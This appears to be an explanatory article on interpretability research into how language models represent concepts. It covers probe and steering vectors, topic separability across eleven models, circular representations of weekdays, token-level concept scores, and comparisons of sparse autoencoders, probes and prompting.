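The direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for French is (0.6, 0.8). Steering with (1, 0) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "roi" over "king" by 0.6, so the text becomes more French. Steering with (1, −0.75) has the same effect on gender and none on language. The best vector for reading gender and the best one for changing it are therefore 37 degrees apart, even though this model satisfies all three claims perfectly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same distinction between the vectors that represent features and the vectors that extract them.

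The hypothesis is stronger than linear separability. Suppose one pair of words lies at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and another at (0, 5) and (1, 9). A threshold of 0.5 on the first unit separates the two values of the concept. But the step between the values is (1, 0) for the first pair and (1, 4) for the second. These steps point in different directions, so no single vector can make both changes.

### Angles that training leaves open

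Earlier methods compare concepts by cosine similarity, which is a problem here because training can't determine the angle between two concept directions. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch or skew all the word vectors $\gamma$ and apply the opposite change to the context vectors $\lambda$ without altering any prediction. Training may still determine whether a concept is linear. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

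To get meaningful angles, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with one in which freely varying concepts are at right angles:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \, v$$

The covariance, taken over the whole vocabulary, also links reading to steering. In the example with four words, multiplying (1, 0) by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives (4, −3), which points along the steering vector (1, −0.75). This works because gender and language are independent across these four words, and the general result assumes this independence for all freely varying concepts. Experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model supported the approach. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) later extended it to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them.

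However, a forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the right angles and other shapes reported in these two papers appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. If so, we learn little about two concepts by finding them at right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which changes to the activations they treat as irrelevant.

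### Scientific topics in eleven models

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, tested separability on a larger scale than most earlier work. They took 14,560 to 20,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of six fields (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics) and recorded each model's activations at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine and counted the pair as separable only if the classifier made no mistakes. The table gives the results for each model's best layer, ordered by the number of activations per token.

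| Model | Activations | Separable pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 | 96.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0 | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 13 | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 14 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 14 | 99.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 4,096 | 14 | 99.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 14 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 15 | 100% |
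| Mistral Small 24B | 5,120 | 15 | 100% |

This result is more informative than separability on a hundred pictures because each pair has more than 31,000 abstracts. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane could almost never separate that many randomly labeled points, even in 5,120 dimensions. The pair that failed most often was computer science and electrical engineering, which overlap in subject matter.

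The improvement with model size is harder to interpret. Saglam and colleagues suggest that larger spaces capture complex meanings better, but a hyperplane in a larger space also has more weights to fit, whatever the activations mean. Reducing all the models' activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting the hyperplanes would help distinguish these explanations.

The fields also differ in vocabulary. When Saglam and colleagues masked the rarest words, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at the 10% threshold, while the other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50% or 60%. Technical terms alone can't explain why those pairs stayed separable, though more common words might. A classifier trained only on word counts would be a useful comparison.

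Topics being separable doesn't show that each has a single direction, or that adding a vector would change the topic. Saglam and colleagues tested steering on a different property, step-by-step reasoning. They subtracted the mean activations for plain questions from the mean activations for the same questions with an instruction to reason step by step. Adding the resulting vector at the last token reliably produced step-by-step answers, although they call the evidence preliminary.

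*Beyond the Black Box* summarises studies that found a "truth direction", with which a linear probe could identify true statements across several topics, and linear representations of quantities such as places and dates. Reading a date with a weighted sum is a stronger result than sorting texts into two groups, because the size of the score also has to be right.

### Steering doesn't establish a single dimension

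*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) studies the concept of whether an answer is correct. It tests separately whether this concept can be changed and how many dimensions it occupies.

In the first test, the researchers steered six models along a learned direction, using 617 held-out questions per model. The effects ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points and were 4.1 to 9.6 points larger than those of perpendicular directions. In the second test, they erased the concept from the activations of five models, after which a detector could do no better than chance. Neither test limits the number of dimensions the concept might occupy, because a vector can have an effect even if it captures only part of what the model uses.

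The third test swapped a small part of the activations between a correct and an incorrect example and checked whether the prediction flipped. Swapping a part with at most five dimensions was enough to flip it. The concept therefore takes up few dimensions, but these results don't show that it lies along a single line.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are a clear case of a concept that needs more than one dimension. Suppose a layer places them at equal distances around a circle:

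| Day | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A line can separate any single day from the other six. For Monday, a threshold of 0.8 on unit 1 is enough, and the same threshold works for each of the other days after a rotation. A user who fitted seven probes would get seven concept vectors that each separate their day perfectly, and might conclude that the hypothesis holds.

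But no single direction gives the order of the days. Along unit 1, Tuesday and Sunday have the same score. Along unit 2, the scores rise until Wednesday, fall until Saturday and then rise again. Along any direction, the scores rise for half of the circle and fall for the other half. At most five consecutive days can be in order.

No single vector can represent "one day later" either. If adding $v$ always led to the next day, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday. Then $7v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero. Moving forward one day on the circle is a rotation of about 51 degrees.

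Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in real models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a two-dimensional representation as reducible, and so not truly two-dimensional, in two cases. Either its coordinates are statistically independent after some rotation and shift, as with latitude and longitude, or it splits into parts that are never active together, as with separate directions for different dog breeds. The circle for the days of the week fits neither description well.

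To search for irreducible representations, they grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had found. Days of the week and months formed circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the years of the twentieth century formed one in GPT-2. They then asked the models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday.

| Model | Days (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
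| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did about as well as guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle affected the answer. They moved the activations from the original day's place on the circle to another day's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. The circle is therefore enough for the models to identify the day in the question. Because the test averaged out everything else, it can't rule out that the models normally use other information about the day too.

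Engels and colleagues describe these circles as linear in a weaker sense, since each lies in a plane. This keeps part of the original hypothesis but replaces the single vector with a plane. They say they don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on their measure of irreducibility, so most concepts may still be one-dimensional, or the search may have missed other shapes.

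### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle of days in Mistral 7B represents time as a continuous quantity, rather than just being a convenient arrangement of seven separate points. The activations for "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday's, and those for "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday's.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) instead suggests that the regions between the seven days aren't meaningful intermediate states. It fits a smooth closed curve through the days and reports higher sensitivity between them than at them, in a pattern that repeats seven times around the curve. The paper acknowledges that the pattern might depend on how one draws the curve, and that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because they have no values in between.

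Both results can be true, because a phrase about Monday night may shift an activation towards Tuesday even if later layers treat the space between the days as empty. A straight steering path from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 radii of the circle's centre, far from every day. Methods that steer along a curve, such as the one in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), are meant for such representations. But if the space between neighbouring days is empty too, a curved path also goes through activations that no ordinary text produces.

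### Most tokens carry a weak signal

The examples so far used one activation vector per text. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token of a text or image separately by taking the dot product of its activation vector and the concept vector. The scores of tokens with and without the concept overlapped heavily. On one set of images, even in the best layers of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of those without it. In a text labelled as joyful, a few tokens had very high scores for "joy", but many were indistinguishable from tokens in other texts.

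Part of the overlap probably comes from the labels. If a whole sentence is labelled "joy", the label also applies to words like "the" and "of", which may not express joy.

Goldberg and colleagues also offer an explanation based on attention, through which each token takes in information from others. In a simplified model of an attention head that responds to the concept, token $i$'s score $s_i$ becomes

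$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are proportional to $e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. High-scoring tokens therefore pay more attention to other high-scoring tokens. Suppose eight tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. After one step, the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.39, and the gap below them only to 1.27. Over several layers, the highest scores pull away from the rest. Eventually attention concentrates on the extreme tokens and the relative differences between the high scores fade, but in the models tested the highest scores stood out before this happened.

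A concept detector can therefore rely on just the highest-scoring tokens. The table compares its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, with those of other methods on the same model. "Prompting" means asking the model whether the concept is present.

| Data | Last token | Average of tokens | Whole-input vector | Prompting | Highest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
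| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Performance fell when the detector included more than the top 5% to 10% of the scores for tokens with the concept. This is a problem for the common practice of using the last token, which ranked lowest or nearly lowest on every dataset except PERSUADE, where prompting did much worse. A concept may have a useful direction even when most tokens score low along it, but a low score on one token is then no evidence that the concept is absent.

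### When people disagree about the concept

All of these tests need labels, and people disagree about the labels for some concepts. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared three pairs of concepts in GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, using 100 sentences per concept. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence. For each pair, they then divided the typical distance between the two concepts' groups of sentences by the typical distance within the groups, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

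| Pair | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science / Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security / theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hate speech / other tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

They also compared how the activations varied within each group. For hate speech, the difference was small in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and not significant in BERT. Adding an instruction to classify the text before each sentence didn't help. They conclude that separation broadly follows how distinct people find the concepts.

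The first two rows don't quite fit this, since BERT separated the two related fields slightly better than computer science and Shakespeare. There is also a simpler explanation for the low figures in the third row. All the hate speech examples and their counterexamples were tweets about the same election, whereas the academic pairs differed in topic. Comparing two undisputed groups from the same tweets, such as supporters of each candidate, would show how much of the drop is due to the disagreement about hate speech.

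A distance ratio can also miss a concept that a linear probe would find easily. Suppose the activations have 2,880 dimensions, as in GPT-OSS-20B, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each. If the concept shifts one dimension by 4, a threshold on that dimension sorts about 98% of texts correctly. But most of the distance between texts comes from noise in the other dimensions, so the ratio of typical distances is only about 1.001. Testing a probe on new tweets would be more informative than computing this ratio.

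### Supervised vectors, sparse autoencoders and prompts

Sparse autoencoders provide a ready-made list of directions, and prompting requires no access to the activations. *AxBench* compared both with supervised methods and found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and prompting worked best for changing the model's output.

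The result for detection follows partly from how the methods work. Both a linear probe and a unit in a standard sparse autoencoder mark one side of a hyperplane, as in the example from Zhang and colleagues. Training a probe can select any hyperplane that suits the labelled examples, but someone using an autoencoder has to pick one from a list learned without labels. The best possible probe therefore never does worse than the best single unit on the probe's own training examples. The comparison also starts from concepts chosen in advance, so it leaves out unsupervised methods' advantage in coverage.

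The ranking of methods is less settled for steering, where no such argument applies. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to *AxBench* by arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It used labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and rated the steered output of Gemma-2-9b-it with *AxBench*'s scheme. The choice of concepts and labels may therefore affect which method performs best.

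For concepts like the days of the week, which a model may represent as a circle, a single vector of either kind may be too small a unit. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, each active for part of it, so Engels and colleagues question whether single features are the right units for explaining how a model calculates. Prompting avoids this problem but doesn't show how the model represents the concept, so its success at changing the output doesn't make it a substitute for a concept vector in an explanation.
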